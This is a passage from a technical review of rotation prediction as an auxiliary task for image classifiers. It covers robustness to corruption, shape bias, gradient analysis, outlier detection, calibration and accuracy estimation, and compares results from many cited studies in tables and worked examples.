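| Reconstruction, then labels (MAE) | 83.6 | 51.7 |
| Both together, then labels (SupMAE) | 83.6 | 48.1 |
| Labels only (DeiT) | 81.8 | 47.4 |

Adding labels to the first stage lowered the mCE by 3.6 points without changing clean accuracy. But the DeiT network's mCE was slightly lower still, even though it was less accurate on clean images. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports an even lower mCE, 45.8%, for its own label-only network of this size. These results show that labels can improve reconstruction training, but not that reconstruction improves robustness to corruption.

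Liang and colleagues describe their network as more robust because it averaged 43.6 over four ImageNet variants, compared with 39.5 for DeiT. It did better on drawings, artistic renditions and naturally difficult photographs, but slightly worse on corruptions. As with jigsaws, a task can help with changes of style but do little for corrupted images.

The networks also differed in training length and other settings, so the 0.7-point mCE difference between SupMAE and DeiT is not strong evidence that reconstruction causes harm. The result could also depend on network size. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, reconstruction pre-training led to a worse mCE than label-only training for the smallest network but a better one for the larger two.

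There is better evidence that labels and reconstruction can work together on clean images. *Improve Supervised Representation Learning with Masked Image Modeling* (Chen, Salz and colleagues, 2023) added a small decoder to an ordinary vision transformer classifier. The decoder predicts tokens (compact codes for pieces of an image) from a partly hidden photograph. The network reached 81.72% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.01 points higher than without this task, and needed no extra computation when classifying.

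This makes it less likely that Gandelsman and colleagues got a poor result from joint training because the two tasks fundamentally conflict. A sensible next test would be to compare the relative mCE on ImageNet-C of the networks with and without the decoder.

### Labelling every pixel

Joint training can also be used for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. This puts different demands on the auxiliary task, because a segmentation network has to find the exact boundaries of small objects, while rotation prediction gives one answer for the whole image.

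Sun, Tzeng and colleagues tested their tasks on segmentation by training with labelled scenes from a computer game and unlabelled photographs of real streets. They scored each class by dividing the overlap between the predicted and correct regions by the total area the two cover. The average score over 19 classes rose from 25.3% to 28.9%, compared with 67.4% for a network trained on labelled street photographs.

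The improvement was uneven. The score for buildings rose from 39.6% to 69.7%, but it fell from 18.1% to 13.5% for poles and from 19.4% to 8.1% for motorbikes. This pattern is consistent with tasks about the whole image helping more with large regions than with small objects. This experiment, like the others in the paper, used target images in training, so it doesn't show what training on source data alone would achieve.

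Depth estimation is a closer match to segmentation because it also makes a prediction for every pixel, in this case its distance from the camera. A network can learn this from consecutive video frames, without measured distances. The network estimates the scene's depth and the camera's movement, uses both to reconstruct one frame from another, and learns from the reconstruction errors.

*Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) combines depth estimation with segmentation and focuses more on robustness than on accuracy under normal conditions. Earlier work had found that learning depth could improve segmentation. The claimed benefit covers noise and adversarial attacks, and may not extend to blur, weather or compression. The method also needs video or another source of multiple views, which a dataset of separate photographs such as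 CIFAR-10 does not provide.

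## Why an auxiliary task might help

Predicting rotations might make a classifier more robust for three main reasons. The task may teach the network to use the shapes of objects, which corruption might damage less than their texture. It may act as a general constraint that keeps the network from depending on fragile features. Or the training steps that improve rotation prediction may happen to improve classification too. More than one could be true, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

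### The case for shape

Hendrycks and colleagues use a picture of a zebra to explain why predicting rotation could teach a network about shape. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra in a clear photograph, but they don't show whether it is upside down. A network that predicts rotation therefore has to learn something about the animal's shape. If noise or blur ruins the stripes but leaves the outline visible, that network should have an advantage.

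This explanation holds only if predicting rotation requires information about shape, joint training makes the classifier use that information, and using it helps the classifier recognize corrupted images.

There is a good argument that predicting rotation usually requires a network to use shape. *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (Jenni, Jin and Favaro, 2020) points out that a small patch of a rotated photograph often looks like a patch from some upright photograph. When it does, the network has to look at a larger part of the image to tell which way up it is.

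Portraits are an exception because eyes and mouths nearly always have the same orientation. A network can detect the rotation from one eye and ignore the rest of the face. Jenni and colleagues found that on CelebA, a dataset of faces, rotation prediction produced significantly worse features than predicting other image changes. If the shape explanation is right, joint training should also give smaller robustness gains on such datasets.

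Rotation prediction also seems to teach networks little about texture. In *Image Enhanced Rotation Prediction for Self-Supervised Learning*, Yamaguchi, Kanai and colleagues (2019) found that features learned from rotations did not classify textures especially well. They then added a task of predicting how strongly an image had been solarised, an effect that inverts its brighter pixels. With the network frozen, a simple classifier trained on its features reached 49.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 43.0% for rotation prediction alone. Solarising the images without training the network to predict the strength gave 43.3%.

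So the rotation features lacked information useful for recognising objects. This is less of a problem in joint training, because the labelled task can supply the missing information. But that also means a jointly trained classifier may continue to rely on texture.

### Do rotation-trained networks use shape?

To find out whether a network prefers shape or texture, researchers show it images in which the two conflict, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. If the network answers "knife" it has used shape, and if it answers "elephant" it has used texture. The usual measure is

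$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}},$$

which leaves out answers that match neither.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured texture bias in networks trained to predict the rotation of ImageNet images. They froze the convolutional layers, trained new final layers on object labels, and tested the networks on 1,200 images whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

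| Network | Convolutional layers trained on | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Clean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | Labels | 17.5 | 41.2 | 29.8 | 57.0 |
| AlexNet | Rotations | 21.6 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 13.5 | 48.2 | 21.9 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Rotations | 14.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 | 44.4 |

Rotation training raised the shape bias of both networks, as the explanation predicts, although both still chose texture more often than shape. ResNet-50, however, became worse at recognising textures and hardly better at recognising shapes, so nearly all of its increase came from a drop in texture answers. If its shape answers had stayed at 13.5%, that drop alone would have raised its shape bias to 31.2%.

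Hermann and colleagues also trained a supervised ResNet-50 with rotated photographs as ordinary augmentation. Its shape bias was 19.4%, compared with 19.5% without the rotations. This fits the earlier control experiment on corrupted images, in which adding rotated photographs without the prediction task did not help. If rotation affects shape bias at all, the effect probably comes from the prediction task rather than the rotated photographs.

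These measurements come from networks whose convolutional layers were trained only on the rotation task. In joint training, the labelled loss also trains those layers and can preserve their use of texture, so the change in shape bias may be much smaller. The largest reported robustness gain was also on different images, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which contain less fine texture than ImageNet's. A direct test would measure shape and texture answers separately in two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with the rotation task.

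Another result from Hermann and colleagues suggests how joint training might work without teaching a network anything new about shape. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of ordinary AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. Using the last convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape in images with conflicting shape and texture 77.9% of the time for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Ordinary networks therefore contain plenty of information about shape, but their final answers make little use of it, and some of it is lost in the last layers.

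A rotation head attached just before the output might preserve this information, because predicting how an image was rotated requires it. If so, a late split between the two heads should work better than an early one. But Sun and colleagues got slightly better results with the earlier split, which counts against this version of the explanation.

Self-supervision in general does not make networks prefer shape over texture. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2020) compared eight networks trained on contrastive tasks with 24 supervised ones. Most of the self-supervised networks had a strong texture bias and were no more robust to image distortions than the supervised networks. The exceptions were the three SimCLR networks, which were trained with strong augmentation. They relied less on texture and did much better on some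 distortions, including uniform noise and low contrast.

Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether SimCLR's training task or its augmentation was responsible. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest it was the augmentation, because their SimCLR network had a shape bias of 37.0% and a network trained on labels with the same augmentation had 40.4%. Neither comparison shows how rotation prediction affects robustness, since Geirhos and colleagues did not test it.

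Measured shape bias also depends on the test images. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that making the background texture less prominent raised the shape bias of every model. Comparisons between networks on the same images are still useful, but a figure such as 32% is not a fixed property of a network.

### Does shape protect against corruption?

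The belief that shape helps comes largely from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), whose subtitle is "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Its networks were trained on photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings, which kept the outlines but replaced the textures. They became more shape-biased and more robust to corruption. But the stylised images also made the training data far more varied, which could have caused the robustness by itself.

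Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated the two possibilities. They took 25,784 training photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and made an edge map of each, a black-and-white drawing of its outlines. Edge maps preserve shape and remove texture but do not add a variety of styles.

The main network, a ResNet-18 with group normalisation, trained for 75 passes on the altered images, then for another 75 on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. Training also randomised the averages and spreads of the network's features on ordinary photographs, which further discourages the use of texture. On 400 images with conflicting cues, this randomisation increased the edge-map network's shape answers from 155 to 193.

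In the next table, the shape and texture columns count answers on 100 conflicting images, and the last column is the average over all ImageNet-C corruptions and severities. The edge-map network includes the feature randomisation, but the network trained only on photographs does not.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
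| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. The most robust network, trained on blended images, gave fewer shape answers than any other except the one trained only on photographs. All the networks had about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in general ability do not explain the results.

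Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylised one. It gave more shape answers, but the stylised network scores higher on the shape-bias formula because it gave almost no texture answers. (The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts.) Their ranking is supported by a separate test, in which they cut photographs into sixteen pieces and shuffled them to destroy the overall shape, and the edge-map network lost more accuracy. The main finding holds whichever measure is used, since edge maps greatly increased shape bias by every measure and did not make the network more robust.

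Edge maps gave no overall benefit in other networks either. Compared with training on photographs alone, they lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 7.0 points in a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, 5.8 in a ResNet-50, 2.5 in a DenseNet-121 and 0.5 in MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Hermann and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to training images raised shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, which fits this view. Training on degraded images can increase a network's shape bias, and that training, rather than the shape bias, may be what makes the network more robust.

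Outlines also probably survive corruption less well than the argument assumes. Heavy noise adds false edges, and blur weakens the real ones. The edge-map network's first layer looked much like a set of edge detectors, which might make it sensitive to both noise and blur.

Mummadi and colleagues weaken the general claim that more shape bias means more robustness, but they do not refute the rotation result, because they did not train any networks to predict rotations. Predicting rotations may teach a network shape information that edge maps do not, such as how an object's parts are arranged. Still, a measured increase in shape bias would not be enough to explain why a jointly trained network handles corruption better.

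### A constraint on the features

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the rotation task as a strong form of regularisation, which means restricting what a network can learn from its training data. Many encoder settings can classify the training photographs correctly. Joint training favours those that also support rotation prediction, and these may be less fragile.

Regularisation usually reduces overfitting, in which a network learns details of the training images that don't apply to new ones. It should therefore improve accuracy on clean test images as well as corrupted ones. The 2019 results fit this account, since the error rate fell by similar proportions on both. In the later ImageNet test, however, clean accuracy barely changed.

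A small invented example shows how a constraint can improve robustness without changing clean accuracy at all. Suppose a network has to separate ships from other objects using two features, a and b. On clean photographs, both equal +1 for a ship and −1 for anything else. The network calculates

$$\text{score} = w_a a + w_b b, \qquad w_a + w_b = 1,$$

and answers "ship" if the score is positive. Whatever the weights, a clean photograph of a ship scores exactly 1, so the labels give the network no reason to prefer one feature over the other.

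Now suppose that noise reverses the sign of a and leaves b alone. With weights of 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b, a noisy ship scores −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, and the network misclassifies it. With the weights swapped, the score is +0.4 and the network classifies it correctly. An auxiliary task that depends on b could push the network towards the better weights without changing its results on clean images.

An auxiliary task that depends on features damaged by corruption would make the network less robust, so calling the task a regulariser doesn't explain why rotation prediction should help. The task also has to favour features that corruption leaves intact, which is close to what the shape explanation claims.

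Such features seem to exist in ordinary networks. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained only on photographs and retrained just the scale and shift settings of its normalisation layers on corrupted images, leaving its convolutional filters unchanged. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur. The network was retrained on the same corruptions it was tested on, so this isn't a defence against unknown corruptions. But it suggests, as Mummadi and colleagues conclude, that ordinary networks learn robust features and give them too little weight. If so, an auxiliary task might help by changing how much weight the network gives to features it already has.

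Another possible reason clean accuracy barely changes is that a network of fixed size has to use some of its capacity for rotations, which could cancel out a benefit from reduced overfitting. Training networks of several sizes could separate the two effects, since using capacity for rotations should hurt accuracy less as the network grows.

Comparing rotation prediction with other regularisers would also help. If any restriction on the features is enough, stronger weight decay should produce similar gains on corrupted images. The 2019 experiment did not include this comparison.

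### When one task's training step helps the other

Sun and colleagues analyzed the gradients of the two tasks' losses. The gradient of a loss shows how the loss changes as each of the network's parameters increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the gradients of two losses point in broadly the same direction, a step that lowers one loss should also lower the other.

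One can compare the directions of the two gradients by computing their inner product, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The inner product is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees.

Sun and colleagues prove that a single step on the auxiliary loss can lower the main loss. They assume that the main loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, and smooth, meaning its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters do. They also assume that the gradients of both losses are never longer than G. If the inner product of the two gradients for an image is greater than a positive number ε, then one step on the auxiliary loss with a learning rate of ε/(βG²) lowers the main loss for that image.

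The reason is visible in a standard bound for smooth functions. Write g_m and g_s for the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses, θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate. Then

$$l_m(\theta - \eta g_s) \;\le\; l_m(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_m, g_s\rangle + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g_s\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term is the benefit from the gradients' agreement, and the last term is an upper bound on the harm from stepping too far. At the chosen learning rate, the benefit is greater than ε²/(βG²) and the harm is at most half that amount, so the main loss must fall.

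Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-layer linear network that predicts numbers instead of classes. A matrix A serves as the shared encoder, and the vectors v and w are the heads for the main and auxiliary tasks. The losses are

$$l_m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(y_1 - v^\top A x)^2, \qquad l_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(y_2 - w^\top A x)^2,$$

where y₁ and y₂ are the correct answers. One step on the auxiliary loss changes the encoder to

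$$A' = A + \eta\,(y_2 - w^\top A x)\,w x^\top .$$

For example, let x = (1, 1), let A be the identity matrix, and let v = (1, 0), so the main prediction is 1. If the correct answer is 2, the main loss is 0.5. The table shows what one auxiliary step with a learning rate of 0.1 does in three cases.

| Auxiliary head w | Auxiliary prediction | Correct auxiliary answer | Inner product of gradients | New main prediction | New main loss |
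|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

In the top row, both predictions are too low and both heads use the first feature, so correcting the auxiliary error also reduces the main error. In the middle row, the auxiliary prediction is too high, and correcting it makes the main prediction worse. In the bottom row, the heads use different features, so the auxiliary step does not change the main prediction.

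Real image classifiers are not convex, so Sun and colleagues also measured the gradients of their jointly trained ResNet-26. For each of the 75 test sets in CIFAR-10-C, they compared the average inner product of the two tasks' gradients in the shared encoder with the improvement from updating the network on test images. The correlation was 0.93 when the network was reset for each image and 0.89 when it kept its updates between images.

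These correlations are strong, but they don't prove that agreement between the gradients causes the improvement. The inner product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. A severe corruption could make both gradients longer and also leave more errors to correct, so the inner product would correlate with the improvement even if the angle between the gradients stayed the same.

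More importantly, both the theorem and the measurements are about updates at test time, so they don't directly explain why a network trained only on source data and then left unchanged should do better on corrupted images.

Once joint training has converged, the gradient of the combined loss averages about zero over the source images. If the two losses have equal weight and nothing else affects the encoder, the average gradients of the two tasks must then point in opposite directions and cancel out, or both be zero. The gradients can still agree on individual images, including corrupted ones, and test-time updates can use this agreement, while a fixed network cannot.

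For a similar explanation to apply to source-only training, the auxiliary gradient on clean source images would have to agree with the main-task gradient on corrupted images. Learning to predict rotations on clean photographs would then also lower the classification loss on noisy ones. Sun and colleagues instead calculated both gradients on the same test images.

One could measure this agreement throughout training without updating the network on corrupted images. It might also help explain why clean accuracy changes little. Late in training, a network classifies most clean photographs correctly and with high confidence, so their main-task gradients are small and a rotation step has little effect on its classification of them. Corrupted photographs still produce large errors and large gradients, so a rotation step can help or harm more.

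## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and knowing when to doubt

After training, Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using the rotation head, which has no role in classifying images, to detect images that belong to none of the known classes. The detector gives each image an anomaly score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system can refuse to answer or pass the image to a person.

### How the detector scores an image

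The score combines the confidence of the class head with the errors of the rotation head. Confidence here means how far the predicted probabilities are from an even spread over the K classes:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p(c \mid x)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It is zero when every class gets the same probability and grows as the network concentrates its probability on one class.

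For the second part, the program rotates the test image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and averages the rotation loss over the four copies, as in training. A network that has learned the usual orientation of ships and horses should have a low loss on new pictures of them and a higher loss on kinds of objects it has never seen.

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues prints the score as the sum of these two parts, which cannot be right. The confidence term is usually higher for familiar images and the rotation term for unfamiliar ones, so adding them makes them work against each other. An anomaly score has to subtract the confidence:

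$$s(x) = -D(x) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in \{0^\circ,\,90^\circ,\,180^\circ,\,270^\circ\}} -\log p_{\text{rot}}\big(r \mid R_r(x)\big).$$

In an invented example with ten classes, the rotation head gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 for a familiar image, but 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 for an unfamiliar one.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of the top class | 0.91 | 0.55 |
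| Probability of each other class | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Confidence term, D | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Average rotation loss | 0.27 | 1.23 |
| Score as printed | 2.12 | 1.69 |
| Score with confidence subtracted | −1.59 | 0.78 |

The printed formula scores the familiar image as more unusual than the unfamiliar one. The paper's good results suggest that the experiments used the correct sign and that only the printed formula is wrong.

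### Eight kinds of outlier

Hendrycks and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the detector on eight sets of outliers. Two consist of random pixels, drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian) or from two values (Rademacher), and a third contains computer-generated blobs. The other five are close-up textures, house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365 and LSUN), and CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's.

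The baseline was the maximum softmax probability, the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. The false-positive columns show how many familiar images the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Outliers | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, rotation | False positives, baseline | False positives, rotation |
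|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3 | 99.0 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Rademacher noise | 97.5 | 99.1 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Blobs | 94.6 | 98.9 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 | 45.4 | 8.9 |
| SVHN | 91.9 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| Places365 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| LSUN | 88.5 | 93.2 | 39.5 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Mean | 91.4 | 96.2 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

The mean false-positive rate fell by nearly half, but textures and house numbers account for almost 60% of that reduction. The rate barely changed on CIFAR-100.

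This pattern makes sense given what the rotation head learns. A patch of gravel has no right way up, so the head can't reliably predict its rotation. Many CIFAR-100 pictures show an object in an ordinary setting, and a network may be able to infer their orientation from the sky or the ground even if it wasn't trained on that kind of object. Scenes also have a sky and a ground, which is consistent with the modest gains on the two scene collections.

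The AUROC for CIFAR-100 did rise by 3.7 points. AUROC covers every threshold, while the false-positive rate in the table is measured at the threshold that catches nearly all the outliers. The rotation score seems to have made some CIFAR-100 images easier to detect but left the hardest ones as hard as before.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when outliers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. At the mean false-positive rate of 16.0%, a detector that catches 95 of them also flags 1,584 familiar images, so only about 6% of its alarms are correct. At the CIFAR-100 rate, it would raise 4,445 false alarms. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, reject AUROC for this reason and report average precision, which depends on what share of the alarms are correct.

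### Better confidence or a second signal?

The rotation task could improve detection in two ways. Joint training might make the class head's confidence a better guide to whether an image is familiar, and the rotation head provides a second signal at test time that an ordinary classifier doesn't have.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the baseline is an ordinary classifier scored by its top probability, and the new detector differs from it in training, measure of confidence and number of signals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much each change contributes. The change in the confidence measure probably matters little, because Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two measures performed similarly. Scoring the jointly trained network by its class confidence alone would separate the effects of the other two changes.

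Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers with rotation prediction as an auxiliary task, then detected anomalies using only the class head's output. One of their scores was the maximum softmax probability. They held out one class of CIFAR-10 or STL-10 at a time, trained on the rest, and tested whether the detector flagged the missing class. They report that the auxiliary task improved detection, so better classifier confidence can explain at least part of the benefit.

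Ahmed and Courville's classifiers also became more accurate on ordinary test images, rising from 95.87% to 96.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.51% to 88.98% on STL-10, with margins of error of at most 0.3 points. This is the clearest evidence so far that the rotation task can raise clean accuracy, although they tuned the weight of the auxiliary loss for validation accuracy and alternated between the two tasks instead of adding their losses. The improved classifiers may partly explain the better detection.

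One-class detection provides evidence for the second signal. In this setting, the training set contains a single class and everything else counts as an outlier. With only one class there is nothing to classify, so the whole score must come from the self-supervised heads.

For this test, Hendrycks and colleagues added shifts to the rotation task. They rotated each CIFAR-10 image to one of four angles and shifted it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels horizontally and vertically, giving 36 versions, and three heads predicted the rotation and the two shifts. The full method's AUROC averaged 90.1% over ten networks, one for each class, and ranged from 77.5% when airplanes were the familiar class to 96.9% for automobiles. Rotation prediction alone reached 83.3%, and a supervised detector trained on a large collection of other images as examples of outliers reached 87.3%.

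On 30 ImageNet classes, the full method reached 85.7%, compared with 56.1% for the supervised detector. Rotation prediction alone reached only 65.3%. Predicting shifts as well raised this to 77.9%, and adding self-attention, which lets a network weigh distant parts of an image against each other, raised it to 84.8%. Predicting whether the image had been resized added the last 0.9 points. Self-supervision can therefore detect outliers without class labels, but on larger images most of the performance above chance came from additions to the rotation task.

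Ahmed and Courville discourage the one-class test. They argue that it doesn't match how classifiers with several classes are used, and that in practice someone who models a single class usually wants to find subtle variations of the same object rather than a different kind of object, such as a truck among horses.

### Retests on harder outliers

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) retested the rotation detector along with about 40 other methods. It divided the outliers for each training set into a near group and a far group. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. For the ImageNet sets, it grouped the outliers by how hard they were to detect.

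The table compares the rotation detector with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network. Figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over three runs except for ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class dataset. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of it.

| Training set | Near, baseline | Near, rotation | Far, baseline | Far, rotation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 96.6 |
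| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |

The 2019 CIFAR-10 result holds up well. On that dataset, the rotation detector had the highest near-outlier score of any method that did not train on outliers. It also improved detection of far outliers on all four training sets, but for near outliers it did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and only slightly better on ImageNet-1K. The rotation signal seems good at detecting images that look very different from the training set, and less reliable for a new kind of object photographed in the usual way. Clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of the baseline except on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 77.3% to 76.0%.

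On ImageNet-1K, methods that change only how the score is calculated, and not the training, did better. ASH, which removes many of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, reached 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones. Combined with AugMix training, it reached 82.2% on near outliers, the best result in the comparison, though no method was best on every dataset.

Using the rotation head also slows the system, because the detector has to process all four copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can require orders of magnitude more computation to run than the simplest detectors.

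Researchers also disagree about what the usual tests measure. Ahmed and Courville argued in 2019 that a detector can tell CIFAR-10 from noise or house numbers by low-level image statistics, and showed that trivial methods did reasonably well on the benchmarks of the time. Even two datasets of object photographs differ in how their makers gathered and processed the images. The tests Ahmed and Courville proposed avoid these differences by taking the familiar and unfamiliar images from the same dataset. In one, a network learns five kinds of spider and has to flag the sixth.

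*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in OOD detection to recognising the dataset rather than novelty, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a benchmark from ImageNet's own validation set. If detectors partly recognise which dataset an image comes from, the largest gains in the 2019 table are the least trustworthy, because they come from textures and house numbers, which differ from CIFAR-10 in many ways.

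### Ranking images is not measuring uncertainty

A reviewer of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues objected that they claim better uncertainty in the title but test outlier detection in the experiments. Outlier detection requires only a yes-or-no answer, and the reviewer wanted experiments showing that the size of a numerical uncertainty estimate makes sense.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that gives its familiar images 99% confidence and its unfamiliar ones 98% has a perfect AUROC, and so does one that gives them 99% and 10%, but only the second would be useful to someone reading the confidence directly.

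Calibration is about the numbers themselves. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort a network's predictions into M bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(m) - \mathrm{conf}(m)\,\big|.$$

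N is the total number of predictions and n_m is the number in bin m. The next table gives an invented example with 100 predictions on clear photographs and 100 on foggy ones, where fog lowers accuracy but not confidence.

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, foggy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 55% | 55% | 30% |

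On the clear photographs the ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 7 points. On the foggy ones it is 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.2 × 25 = 28 points. Overall accuracy fell by 21 points, from 74% to 53%, and the ECE rose by the same amount because confidence did not change.

Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, list several weaknesses of the ECE. It covers only the top class, and its value depends on the number of bins. Most networks are very confident most of the time, so a few bins can determine nearly all of the ECE. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a network gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of cats and dogs, and is right about 70% of the cats and 90% of the dogs, the ECE is zero. For these reasons they also use several other measures, including the Brier score, the squared difference between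 the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

Joint training might improve calibration on corrupted images, but direct measurements are hard to find, and Hendrycks and colleagues report none. The gain in accuracy doesn't show that calibration improved, because calibration also depends on confidence. If the rotation task raised accuracy and confidence by the same amount, the gap between them would not change.

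The nearest evidence comes from Sambyal and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with joint rotation training on 35,000 retinal scans, 220,000 small images of lymph-node tissue, and 317 chest X-rays. They used the same two-headed design as in 2019. They report that rotation training, starting from a pre-trained network, gave significantly better calibration than fully supervised training, with similar or better accuracy. They suggest that the auxiliary task acts as a regulariser.

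This is encouraging, but the result may have little to do with orientation. A slice of tissue has no right way up, so on those images the rotation head should do little better than chance unless it memorises the training set. The loss that Sambyal and colleagues print also trains the class head on rotated images, whereas the 2019 loss used only upright ones for that head. Their networks therefore received rotation augmentation as well, which suits tissue much better than photographs of ships and could itself have improved calibration. The results also come from medical datasets, not from images with added noise or fog.

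Anyone with a jointly trained network and CIFAR-10-C could fill this gap with little effort, since calculating the ECE requires only the class probabilities and the labels.

### Rotation accuracy as an estimate of classification accuracy

The rotation head can also help estimate a classifier's accuracy on a whole collection of images from new conditions. Measuring that accuracy directly normally requires labels, but measuring accuracy at predicting rotations does not, because a program can rotate the images and check the predictions.

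Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, tested whether rotation-prediction accuracy and classification accuracy rise and fall together. They trained networks jointly on both tasks and measured both accuracies on hundreds of altered test sets. For CIFAR-10, they used the 75 sets of CIFAR-10-C and made 425 more by combining three random edits, such as sharpening and colour temperature changes.

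| Training set | Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Five designs | 0.975 to 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 | Three designs | 0.910 to 0.950 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 0.921, 0.919 |
| COCO, 12 classes | ResNet-50 | 0.883 |

These correlations are high, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the two heads sharing the same features. A change that degrades those features hurts both tasks.

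The correlation holds for one network across many test sets, and does not mean that networks better at predicting rotations are better classifiers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a VGG-11 predicted 91.3% of rotations and 92.5% of classes correctly, while a ResNet-44 predicted fewer rotations (88.8%) and more classes (93.7%). The correlation also does not show that improving one task would improve the other. *Improving Self-supervised Learning for Out-of-distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier* (2022) trains for higher rotation accuracy to raise classification accuracy on new test sets, and claims an improvement. That claim needs its own evidence, since the correlation would exist even if rotation training did nothing for classification.

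To turn the correlation into an estimate, Deng and colleagues fitted a straight line,

$$a_{\text{class}} = w_1\,a_{\text{rot}} + w_0,$$

to the altered test sets, for which they had labels. They then used it on real collections that the network had not seen.

| Trained on | Tested on | True accuracy (%) | Estimate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
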